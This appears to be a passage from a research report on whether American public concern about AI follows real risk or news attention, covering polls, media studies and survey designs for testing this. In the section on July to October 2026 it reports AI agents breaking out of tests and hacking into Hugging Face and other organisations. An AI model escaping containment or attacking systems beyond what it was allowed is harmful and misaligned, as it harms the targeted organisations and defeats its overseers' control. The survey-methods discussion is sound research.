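2. A dramatic event makes people notice. They are frightened, but also confident that society can solve the problem.
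3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Interest fades as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over the news.
5. The problem stays in the background, with occasional short revivals of interest.

Downs thought that conditions were usually worse before the public became interested in a problem than by the time it did. If so, public concern can rise while the danger is falling.

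Downs's cycle describes salience, which for AI is very different from concern. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from around the start of June 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So about 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue, hardly more than among other voters. This doesn't fit any of Downs's stages well, because many people already believed the most alarming claim about AI but few treated it as urgent.

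In *The Issues of the Sixties* (1973), G. Ray Funkhouser counted articles on 14 issues in three American news magazines and compared the counts with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. The two rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.78. This doesn't prove that the magazines led public opinion, since editors also print what their readers already care about. The coverage matched official statistics much less well. Coverage of the Vietnam War, campus protests and urban riots peaked a year or two before the events did, so a reader who judged the war by its coverage would have thought it was winding down while it was still escalating.

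Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues described a fuller mechanism in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). News of an accident reaches most people through scientists, officials, reporters, campaigners and friends, who each pass on only part of the information and add an interpretation. The public then reacts. Customers stay away and legislators hold hearings, which produces more news. A small accident can set off a large reaction if the technology is unfamiliar, because people take the accident as a sign of what might come next.

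The same process can also make a danger seem smaller. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, causes thousands of lung cancer deaths in the United States every year, yet few people think about it. Because the theory allows for both effects, it can fit any level of public worry about AI. The claim that society has amplified a risk therefore means little without a separate estimate of how large the risk is.

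### Learning about a danger that was already there

People often learn about a real danger through the attention it gets. In 1958 Gallup found that 44% of Americans believed smoking caused cancer, and by 1968 78% did. Cigarettes were about as deadly in both years, but people were right to become more concerned. Between the two polls, scientists had published more evidence, the US Surgeon General had endorsed it and newspapers had reported it.

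People depend on the news even more for AI, because hardly anyone can observe its most serious failures. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that when OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test in the summer of 2026 and hacked into another company, neither company knew at first. Someone who became worried only after reading about it was responding both to media attention and to a real event.

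What matters is whether the coverage contains anything new. A woman who reads ten articles about one break-in has learned of one break-in. If she is more frightened after the tenth article than after the first, repetition has probably done it. (She could reasonably take the number of articles as a hint that people who know more than she does think the event is important, though Funkhouser's results suggest this is not a very reliable hint.)

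### Thirty years of the New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) tracks attention to AI over a longer period than any of the opinion series. Fast and Horvitz collected every New York Times article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million, and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned artificial intelligence or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated it on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic about AI's future, and marked whether it expressed particular hopes or fears.

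The share of articles that discussed AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, and both kinds increased after 2009. But the share of AI articles that mentioned humans losing control of AI more than tripled from the 1980s. Negative views of AI's effect on work became much more common, and positive ones less so.

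Fear can therefore spread even when most coverage is cheerful. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles about AI one year, 2 of which mention losing control of it, and 400 articles a few years later, 24 of which do. The share has only tripled, from 2% to 6%, and the average tone may not have changed, but a regular reader now comes across the idea twelve times as often.

The danger had not grown in any way that readers could have experienced. AI in 2016 could label photographs and had just beaten a champion at the board game Go, but it could hardly have escaped anyone's control. Readers may still have been responding to real progress, if it made dangerous AI seem closer.

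Fast and Horvitz say the cause of the rise in coverage is unclear. The rise followed both big advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California, where scientists had discussed AI's long-term effects. (Horvitz had co-chaired the panel that organised the meeting.) The timing fits an explanation based on AI's capability as well as one based on attention.

The figures for particular fears are rough. The workers marked only 231 mentions of losing control in 30 years, even though one worker's vote was enough to count a mention. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. They also found a similar rise in talk of losing control among Reddit users between 2010 and 2015, so the trend wasn't limited to one newspaper. But Reddit users may have been discussing the same news stories,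 and most of the public wasn't writing about AI.

### Why holding coverage constant can mislead

Because news coverage is a mediator, comparing only months with equal amounts of it can hide most of a new model's effect on worry. Suppose that in an ordinary month newspapers print 100 articles about AI, and 50% of people say it worries them. In a month when a company releases a striking new model, they print 300 articles, and 56% of people are worried. The release has raised worry by six points. Suppose that one of those points came from people who tried the model, and the other five from people who read about it, at 2.5 points for every 100 extra articles:

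worry = 50 + 1 × (release) + 2.5 × (extra articles ÷ 100)

Suppose the release of an AI model leads newspapers to print 200 extra articles. If a researcher controls for the number of articles, the estimated effect of the release on public concern will be one point. That estimate leaves out any concern the release caused through the extra coverage, so it does not show that the model hardly mattered.

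Comparing months with equal coverage can even give the estimate the wrong sign. If newspapers print 300 articles about AI in a month without a release, something else must have prompted the coverage, such as a break-in, and it may have pushed worry up to 60%. Among months with 300 articles, worry would then be four points lower in those with a release, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that new models reduce worry.

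Researchers should adjust for news coverage when it is a confounder, meaning that it affects both AI's power and public concern. Enthusiastic articles in one year can attract investment that pays for better models the next year, and the same articles can worry some readers. To adjust for this earlier coverage, researchers have to separate what newspapers printed before a release from what they printed because of it, which a monthly count of articles doesn't do.

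A researcher who wants to know whether worry about AI followed risk has to measure the risk as well as the news coverage. Even a perfect estimate of how much worry comes through the news would not separate attention from risk. A count of articles gives the same weight to an accurate report of a break-in as to a rumour. If AI became more dangerous and people learned this from newspapers, a researcher who measured only coverage would attribute all of the resulting worry to it.

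### Measuring risk independently

The most obvious measure of risk is a count of harmful incidents. Stanford University's AI Index 2025 reports 233 in 2024, up from 149 in 2023. These figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and misuses whose contributors rely heavily on press reports. If journalists become more interested in AI, they will find more incidents, and the count can rise even if AI is no more dangerous. The public reads the same articles, so public concern would then rise with the count because of attention alone.

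The date when people learn of an incident also matters. According to Anadolu Agency (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. A database sorted by date of disclosure would show the danger rising in July, while one sorted by date of occurrence would show it rising in April, before the public knew about the break-ins and could worry about them.

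Accident counts also need to be compared with the number of agents in use. If companies run ten times as many agents and have five times as many accidents, the accident rate per agent has halved, but society suffers more harm. Either the rate or the total harm could reasonably be called the risk.

Developers' safety thresholds depend less on press coverage. The largest AI companies describe in advance what a dangerous model could do, test new models against that description, and promise stricter safeguards for any that match it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the top level on its scale for hacking ability.

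But the developer defines the threshold, runs the tests and can revise both. It may also classify a model early as a precaution, as OpenAI did in February when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" on the same scale. A threshold measures what a model could do, but the risk also depends on who can use it and what the safeguards prevent. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's full hacking abilities, so the risk to the public may have risen by less than the rating suggests. News of the rating could also frighten people who would otherwise never have noticed the model.

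Experts can consider factors that no count or threshold includes. The Straits Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. Nobody can check such an estimate against a record of similar events, and other experts give very different numbers. Experts who speak out are also unlikely to be typical of their profession. Asking the same random sample of researchers every year and tracking how their answers change would be better. Even then, one dramatic news story could move experts' estimates and the public's at the same time.

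These measures have different flaws, so they are more useful together. If recorded incidents rose with press interest while safety ratings and expert estimates stayed the same, the rise would more likely reflect greater attention than greater risk. In the summer of 2026, however, incidents, a new safety rating and expert warnings all came within about nine weeks.

### July to October 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later examined the agents' behaviour and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins at the end of the month. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

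Soon afterwards an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development, and the heads of rival companies endorsed it. By 25 September OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press.

At least seven national polls on AI followed between 13 September and 13 October. When Quinnipiac University repeated its question about harm and good in September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. The share who expected more good than harm was 34% both times. The September poll's dates (24–27 September) and sample size (1,202 adults) come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Al-Ahed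 is a partisan Lebanese outlet, but its other figures match Quinnipiac's release. The margin of error on the change is nearly five points, so a small rise or fall would not have shown up, but a large rise would have. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that the share expecting more harm than good had already risen by 11 points in the year to March, and the events of the summer cannot explain that rise.

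Reuters and Ipsos asked what impact AI was having on society. The Straits Times reports that 36% called it negative in August and 39% did in a poll that ended on 20 September, the highest share since Reuters and Ipsos first asked in March. With 1,277 people in the September poll and about as many in August, the margin of error on the change would be about four points, so the three-point rise may be real or due to chance. Americans also knew about the first break-in by August, so comparing the two polls can't show what effect it had.

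The polls also show no sign of a sudden change in views on AI and jobs. In a mid-May poll reported by CBS News (2026), most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, describes this worry as long-standing. By contrast, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a poll of 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

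Quinnipiac's question may be a poor way to detect the effect of these events. A woman who uses a chatbot to plan her meals may have become afraid that AI agents will one day escape human control, while still expecting AI to do her more good than harm this year.

### Comparing unlike questions

Comparing answers to similar but different questions can make public opinion seem to change sharply when it hasn't. In an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Compared with the 39% in September, negative opinion seems to have risen by 18 points in three weeks.

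But half of the people in the September poll were unsure or didn't answer, while almost everyone in the October poll chose a side. Among those who gave an opinion in September, 78% were negative (39 of every 50), so by this measure negative opinion fell by 21 points. Neither change is meaningful, because the two polls asked different questions.

The same problem affects views on the speed of development. In a poll of 9–11 May, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026), compared with 65% at the end of the month (YouGov, 2026). These figures are not directly comparable, because the three published answers add up to 100% in the first poll but only 88% in the second. Among people who chose one of those three answers in the second poll, 74% said too fast.

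*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults surveyed from 24 to 28 September thought AI was developing too quickly. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, conducted the survey. Comparing this figure with YouGov's does not show that Americans became less concerned over a summer of break-ins, because AP-NORC recruits its panel at random and YouGov's is opt-in.

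Poll results vary most on extinction. *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), from the conservative American outlet Blaze News, describes a poll of 2,064 adults that the firm Public First ran for Politico in the three days after Amodei's essay. The table compares it with three other polls.

| Poll in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June (registered voters) | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
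| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or poses a significant risk of it | 37% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

The Quinnipiac figure is much higher partly because people can be concerned about something they think is improbable, just as a homeowner may be very concerned about fire without expecting one. The figures could be misread as showing panic that built all summer and collapsed in October.

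Earlier questions in a survey may matter less. In 2023 YouGov repeated a poll on extinction without the preceding questions about a pause and AI's "profound risks", and got almost identical results.

### Why the causes cannot be told apart

Nearly all the polls took place after nearly all the events. The table lists the polls and events in order, and the dates of the October poll come from Roser.

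| Dates in 2026 | Event | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| 19–23 March | | Quinnipiac |
| 22–28 June | | Pew |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins | |
| August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Reuters/Ipsos |
| 1–3 September | OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" and begins to release it | |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace | |
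| 13–21 September | | Politico/Public First, CBS/YouGov, Reuters/Ipsos, Economist/YouGov |
| 24–28 September | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models | Quinnipiac, AP-NORC |
| 9–13 October | | ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos |

If worry did rise between August and mid-September, as the Reuters/Ipsos figures weakly suggest, the cause could have been the release of a stronger model, the resignation or Amodei's essay. Nobody interviewed comparable samples between these events, so their effects can't be separated. The late September polls don't isolate a cause either, because news of OpenAI's second pause broke while Quinnipiac and AP-NORC were still interviewing, so some respondents had heard about it and others couldn't have.

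More frequent polls would solve only part of the problem, because each event probably changed both attention and beliefs about risk, and some may have changed the risk itself. A stronger model can do more damage, and its release also attracts news coverage. A pause in training may make people safer while alarming them, because they will wonder what the company found. The break-ins showed that some systems were already more dangerous than most people had assumed, though they didn't make AI more dangerous.

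The Reuters/Ipsos poll measured attention directly and found that 69% of Americans had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to follow such news, so greater worry among those who followed it would not prove that the news caused it.

People could also have become worried for reasons that had little to do with these events. The midterm elections were approaching, and data centres had become a campaign issue. Birnbaum reports that in Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise.

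One person can worry about AI for several reasons at once. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* quotes a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He then brings up the 1984 film *The Terminator*.

The political split in Pew's surveys also appears in worry about extinction. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Extinction would affect both groups equally, so a change in the real risk can't by itself explain why only liberals became more worried.

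People's specific worries give only weak clues. In the October poll, more people saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems (73%) than of widespread job losses (65%), which fits the summer's news of break-ins. But when Quinnipiac asked Americans in September which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. If the break-ins had dominated people's thinking, more should have chosen AI agents. Without earlier results for comparison, neither poll shows a change.

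### A year of fast progress without the drama

By contrast, Epoch AI's capabilities index made its largest measured gain from August 2024 to June 2025, a period without a comparable run of break-ins, pauses and warnings. Public concern measured by Pew Research Center (2026) hardly changed over that period.

Answers to other survey questions changed during the same months. YouGov found that the share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in the spring, and the share expecting a negative effect on their own lives rose from 22% to 28%. By the summer, YouGov reported a further increase in negative expectations for society. These results are compatible with Pew's, because someone whose expectations get worse can still feel "equally concerned and excited", but they make it harder to say that fast progress didn't change public opinion.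 Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare, so conclusions depend heavily on a few questions.

If people respond to dramatic events and not to capability, public concern in the autumn of 2026 should be very different from concern in the summer of 2025. Concern rose between the two years on Quinnipiac's question, but the rise came before the dramatic events. Pew's June 2026 survey ended 13 days before the first break-in, so its next survey could be more informative. A large rise would suggest that something in those months had worried people, though it might have been the break-ins, Astra or the executives' warnings.

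## How a stronger test would be designed

Yearly surveys can't separate the effect of a break-in on public concern from that of a model release a few weeks later, but a daily survey might. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes an automated system that has surveyed 11 American adults a day since 18 April 2024. Jones, the sociologist who compared views of artificial general intelligence in 2021 and 2023, pays for the system himself.

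### Eleven people a day

Respondents say how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". Jones scores their answers from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). Every day his software picks 11 people at random from about 90,000 eligible members of Prolific, the paid-survey website, and then publishes their anonymised answers. Each respondent gets 30 cents, so the survey costs about $4.40 a day with fees. (One reviewer asked why he hadn't run it hourly.)

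Jones had asked a similar question by hand every week from 2020 to April 2022. In 82 weeks, average support never fell below the midpoint of the scale. But the weekly survey ended seven months before ChatGPT launched, and the daily one began more than 16 months after, so neither covered the jump in concern in 2023.

By 31 May 2026 the daily survey had reached 8,551 people. Average support was 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the last 30. Jones fitted two straight lines to the series. The lines show support rising by 0.41 points a year until about 18 April 2025, give or take about five weeks, and then falling by 0.98 points a year.

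The conclusion depends heavily on when the data end. Jones (2024), in *Americans’ Support for AI Development*, had 214 days of data and couldn't tell whether support was rising. *New Study by Dr. Jason Jeffrey Jones Tracks Daily Support for AI* (PR Newswire, June 2025) announced that Americans were growing more supportive, but Jones later estimated that support had started to fall two months before the announcement.

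AI improved quickly both before that date, when support was rising, and after it, when support was falling. This is some evidence against the claim that concern rises steadily with AI's power, though people can support AI's development and still worry about it.

Jones reports no test of whether particular releases or incidents moved support, and he doesn't link the turn in April 2025 to any event. He suggests event studies only for two other questions in the survey, about trust in other people and willingness to take risks. Anyone could run an event study on AI support, because the data are public. Jones plans to continue the survey until at least June 2027, so it should cover the break-ins of summer 2026.

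With 11 people a day, however, only a very large effect would show up. Individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, judging by Jones's comparison of men and women, so an average over 30 days, or 330 people, has a margin of error of about 0.17 points. (Jones gives about 0.05, which looks too small.) A comparison of the month before an event with the month after would reliably detect only a shift in support of about 0.35 points or more, which is two-thirds of the fall between the first and last months of the series.

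The sample is also unusual in that only about 5% of Jones's respondents were 65 or over. He recruits new people every day, so some of the change could come from a shift in who belongs to Prolific.

The survey also asks people to explain their answers, which could help researchers work out what respondents are reacting to. The odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity rose about 6.5-fold each year. People who mentioned these seem to have been thinking about data centres rather than what the latest model could do.

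### How many people a test needs

Before choosing a design, researchers should decide on the smallest change they want to detect. Suppose it is two percentage points, from 50% worried to 52%. The usual standard is 80% *power*, meaning that if the change is real, four out of five such studies would find it statistically significant at the 5% level. For two separate random samples, the number of people needed in each is

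n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² = 9,800

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 0.5s are the proportions of people who are worried and not worried, and the 2 accounts for sampling error in both samples.

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June. With two samples of that size, a pollster could detect a change of about 3.4 points. Pollsters also weight answers to match the population, which makes estimates less precise. Pew's published margin of error implies that weighting raises the detectable change to about 3.6 points. Halving the detectable change requires four times as many people, so a slightly larger sample wouldn't let a pollster detect much smaller changes.

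A daily survey would need about 327 people a day to detect a two-point change from one 30-day period to the next. At Jones's rates, that would cost about $48,000 a year, but a probability sample would cost far more.

### Comparing changes with changes

With enough surveys, a researcher could estimate how concern responds to capability, price and harm together. The regression would use changes instead of levels, because any two series with a trend tend to correlate. For surveys every three months, it could be

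ΔW = a + b·ΔC + c·ΔP + d·ΔH + e

where

- ΔW is the change in the share of people who say AI worries them, in percentage points.
- ΔC is the change in the best score on the capabilities index among models the public can use.
- ΔP is the number of times the price of a fixed capability has halved.
- ΔH is the amount of new harm on record, such as layoffs or break-ins caused by AI, dated by when the public learned of it.
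- a is the change in concern that would happen anyway.
- b, c and d are the effects to be estimated. If b is 0.2, for example, a five-point gain on the index goes with a one-point rise in concern.
- e is everything else, including sampling error.

The steady version predicts a positive b, the price version a positive c, and the harm version a positive d. The equation leaves out news coverage because coverage is a mediator. Harm may be a mediator too, since better AI can cause layoffs that then worry people. Because the equation includes harm, b measures only the effect of capability that doesn't pass through recorded harm. To estimate the total effect, a researcher would rerun the regression without ΔH.

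This design can show whether concern rises faster when AI improves faster, but it needs far more data than anyone has. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) charts six surveys, which give only five changes for estimating four unknowns. More frequent surveys would help, but slowly. If b is 0.2 and the index's quarterly gains typically differ from their average by two points, a simple version of the regression would need about 20 years of quarterly surveys with samples like Pew's to detect the effect.

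The index's steady recent growth makes the effect of capability even harder to estimate. Epoch AI finds that the best score has followed a straight line since September 2024. If capability rises by the same amount every quarter, nobody can distinguish its effect from *a*, the change that would have happened anyway. The effect can be estimated only from quarters in which AI improved unusually fast or slowly.

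The main threat is a confounder such as a recession, when companies might lay people off, blame AI and cut their prices in the same quarter. Some of the resulting gloom would then appear in the regression as an effect of AI. A price cut may also take a year to reach workplaces. Researchers can allow for this by using earlier values of ΔP, but they need to choose the length of the delay before seeing the results.

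### Catching an event in the middle of a survey

Important events sometimes happen while a survey is under way. *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, by Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, explains how researchers can use this timing. Its example is the January 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo, which took place during European Social Survey interviews in France. The paper compares satisfaction with the government among people interviewed before and after the attack.

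A study of AI would follow the same steps:

1. Find a survey whose interviews began before the event and ended after it.
2. Divide respondents by whether they answered before or after the news broke.
3. Check that the two groups are similar in age, education, work and region, and adjust for any differences.
4. Compare how worried they are.
5. Repeat the comparison with only the days closest to the event, and with dates on which nothing happened.

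The method estimates the short-term effect of the event, including the effect of the news coverage and official reactions that immediately follow. It assumes that the date of a person's interview is unrelated to how worried they would have been without the event, and that nothing else that affects worry changed at the same time.

Interview dates are rarely random. In 18 of the 21 countries in the European Social Survey's 2014 round, people who needed more contact attempts were interviewed later. Respondents who were older, less educated or out of work tended to be interviewed earlier. If OpenAI released a model halfway through such a survey, the "after" group would contain more people with jobs, so worry about jobs might rise even if nobody had heard of the model. A *rolling cross-section*, which assigns people to interview days at random, reduces this problem, but people can still put off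 answering.

Companies also choose when to release models and disclose accidents. A company that expects bad publicity might publish its news during a bigger story, which would mix the effects of the two. And some people will have formed an opinion of a long-awaited model before it appears. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, point out that few events are wholly expected or wholly unexpected, and advise researchers to say exactly what they are comparing the event with. For example, comparing a release with a last-minute postponement is different from comparing it with a case where no release was ever announced.

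Trends can also create false effects. Jones estimates that support for AI has been falling by 0.98 points a year since April 2025. At that rate, support will on average be about 0.08 points lower in the 30 days after any later date than in the 30 days before it, even if nothing happened.

*Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* measured how often the method produces false positives, using surveys from 40 countries between 2002 and 2024. It reports more than 45 million *placebo tests*, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. Standard methods found a significant effect at more than twice the expected 5% rate, mainly because of trends and changes in who was answering. The paper proposes a correction based on the false-positive rate in each setting. A researcher with Jones's data could therefore first test hundreds of uneventful dates to see how large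 a jump occurs by chance.

The method also needs large samples. Even if exactly half of AP-NORC's 2,140 respondents in September 2026 had answered before the news of OpenAI's second pause, the poll could have detected only a change of about six points or more.

Many respondents may never hear of the event. If 30% hear about a new model and become 10 points more worried on average, the national figure rises by only three points. A pollster should therefore ask whether people have heard of the event, though those who have will differ from the rest in other ways.

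### Asking the same people again

A panel survey follows the same people over time, so if the average answer changes among those who respond every time, some of them must have changed their answers. In their Twitter study, Rauchfleisch and colleagues had to infer from the dates users joined that sceptics had arrived late. A panel could show directly whether early enthusiasts had become critical.

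Re-interviewing the same people also makes a survey more precise, because most of the differences between individuals cancel out. Suppose 11% of people become worried between two interviews, 9% stop being worried and 80% give the same answer. Detecting that net rise of two points would take about 3,900 people interviewed twice, compared with two separate samples of 9,800 people each. Pew Research Center already draws its respondents from a standing panel, so it could use this design.

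The interviews should cover more than worry. A useful panel would ask each person:

- how capable they think AI is, using specific tasks
- how likely they think it is to cause serious harm, and what kind
- how much it worries them, and how often they think about it
- whether they use AI, whether their employer requires it, and whether they have lost work to it

Suppose a legal secretary says in March that AI can't draft a contract, says in June that it can, and becomes worried about her job in September. That order fits the idea that noticing what AI could do made her worry. If she becomes worried in June and changes her mind about contracts only in September, the worry probably had another cause. Repeated surveys of the same few thousand people would be much more informative than one-time answers from as many people, though they still wouldn't prove what caused the worry.

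The main threat is that the interviews themselves change people, which Bertoli and colleagues call *panel conditioning*. Someone who has never thought about AI may start reading about it because a pollster asked, or may repeat an earlier answer to seem consistent, which would hide a real change. Short gaps between interviews make this worse, but long gaps leave more time for other events to affect people's answers. Bertoli and colleagues propose a modified panel, the "dual randomized survey", for cases where answering the same questionnaire twice could affect the second set of answers. A pollster could also interview a new random sample alongside the panel each time. If the new respondents were noticeably more or less worried than the panel members, conditioning would be a likely reason.

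People also drop out between surveys. Researchers can limit the comparison to those who answered both times, but if the most frightened people stop answering, those who remain no longer represent the country.

A panel also can't separate the effects of a release and a break-in if both happen between two interviews. *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Bargsted, 2025) explores combining panel data with the unexpected-event method. For AI, researchers could spread each round of interviews over several weeks and interview panel members in random order. If an event happened during a round, some members would have answered just before it and others just after, and researchers could compare both groups' answers with their earlier ones.

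### Varying capability and risk separately

Existing experiments have mostly changed capability together with something else, such as cost or the kind of threat. A *factorial experiment* changes two things independently. Each participant would read one of four descriptions of an AI system, chosen at random. The system can do tasks that take a skilled person either ten minutes or a week, and independent testers judge the chance that it will cause serious harm to be either very low or substantial. All other wording stays the same. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

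| Share worried | Low stated risk | High stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute tasks | 40% | 52% |
| Week-long tasks | 42% | 60% |

Greater capability raises worry by 2 points when the stated risk is low and by 8 points when it is high, an average of 5. The 6-point difference between these effects is the *interaction*. Higher risk raises worry by 12 points when capability is low and by 18 points when it is high, an average of 15. In this example, people respond three times as strongly to risk as to capability, and capability matters mostly when they already think the system is dangerous.

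Detecting an average effect of five points would take about 3,100 participants in total. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take about 12,600, because it compares four small groups instead of two large ones. Many experiments are too small to do this, so their failure to find an interaction is weak evidence that none exists.

The biggest problem is that participants may not believe the descriptions. Someone who reads that an AI can do a week's work by itself may assume it is dangerous whatever the testers say. The experiment would then seem to show that capability alone causes worry, when the worry came from a risk the reader inferred. Participants should therefore also say how capable and how dangerous they think the system is. If they think the AI that can do a week's work is more dangerous even when the stated risk is the same, that would itself show that people treat power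 as a sign of danger.

The comparison of 5 points with 15 also depends on the wording. "Substantial" risk may be a stronger phrase than "week-long tasks", so a better experiment would describe several levels of both capability and risk. The experiment can show how people respond to this information, but not how often it reaches them.

### Choosing the events before seeing the answers

AI companies release models so often that a researcher can find one shortly before almost any rise in concern. If concern doesn't rise after a release, the researcher can easily decide that the model wasn't important enough to count. If a researcher tests 20 events that had no effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% at the usual 5% level. That chance rises to 88% if the real false-positive rate is 10%, as the placebo tests suggest it can be. *Fitting z-curves to estimate the size of the UESD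 file drawer* (Frese, 2024) examines the related problem of unexpected-event studies that researchers never publish.

Researchers should register the list of events, the survey question and the length of the comparison before looking at the answers. Future events can't be listed in advance, so researchers have to register a rule for classifying them instead. A release might count as a large gain if it raises the best score on the capabilities index by at least three points, using the first score Epoch AI publishes. An event might count as loud if a fixed set of newspapers prints more than a certain number of articles about it within a week. People who haven't seen the polls should make any judgements the rule leaves open. Jones has done something similar by publishing a forecast that average support will be +0.01 in December 2026, which his own data can contradict.

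The most useful events are those in which capability and attention don't move together:

| | Little coverage | Heavy coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain in capability | Shows whether people react to what AI can do without being told about it | Capability and attention are mixed together |
| No gain in capability and no harm | Shows how much concern moves by chance | Shows whether attention alone causes worry |

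Studying a striking release that dominates the news would not distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that concern will rise after it. After a large improvement that newspapers ignore, concern should rise only if people notice the improvement through use or at work. After a widely publicised but harmless event, such as a frightening film or a false rumour about a chatbot, concern should rise only if attention alone is enough to raise it.

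In June 2022, a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. This was close to an event that draws a lot of publicity but does no harm. Pew's next survey showed no visible change in concern, but it came six months later, when a brief scare could already have faded. Jones's weekly survey could not have recorded one because it had ended in April.

Quiet improvements are harder to study because few people encounter them. A panel with many extra programmers, translators or other heavy users of AI would help. Researchers would also need a good measure of attention. A general question about how much people have heard about AI is too blunt. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 48% of Americans had heard "a lot" about AI in February 2026, compared with 47% in June 2025, although Pew had dropped the question's introduction between the two surveys. Article counts, combined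 with questions about whether people had heard of a particular event, would be more sensitive.

### What would count against each version

To count against one of the four versions, a study should be precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that matters, for example two points. If the study is too small, a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't refute the version.

| Version | Most useful test | Result that would count against it |
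|---|---|---|
| Steady: concern rises in step with capability | The regression, and a panel around quiet improvements | Concern rises no faster after large gains than after small ones |
| Visibility: concern jumps when people see what AI can do | A panel around releases that meet a rule set in advance | People rate AI as much more capable after a release but are no more worried |
| Price: concern rises as cheap AI spreads | A panel comparing occupations where AI use grows quickly with similar ones where it doesn't | Concern rises no more where cheap AI has spread than elsewhere |
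| Harm: concern follows damage | Interviews before and after well-known harms, compared with loud but harmless events | People blame AI for serious harm but are no more worried, or harmless publicity worries them just as much |

The factorial experiment provides evidence about the first two versions. If people accept that one system is far more capable than another but no more dangerous, and they are equally worried about both, then capability alone is a poor explanation for concern.

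Concern that stays flat after a release is evidence against the visibility version only if the panel's answers show that people noticed what the new model could do.
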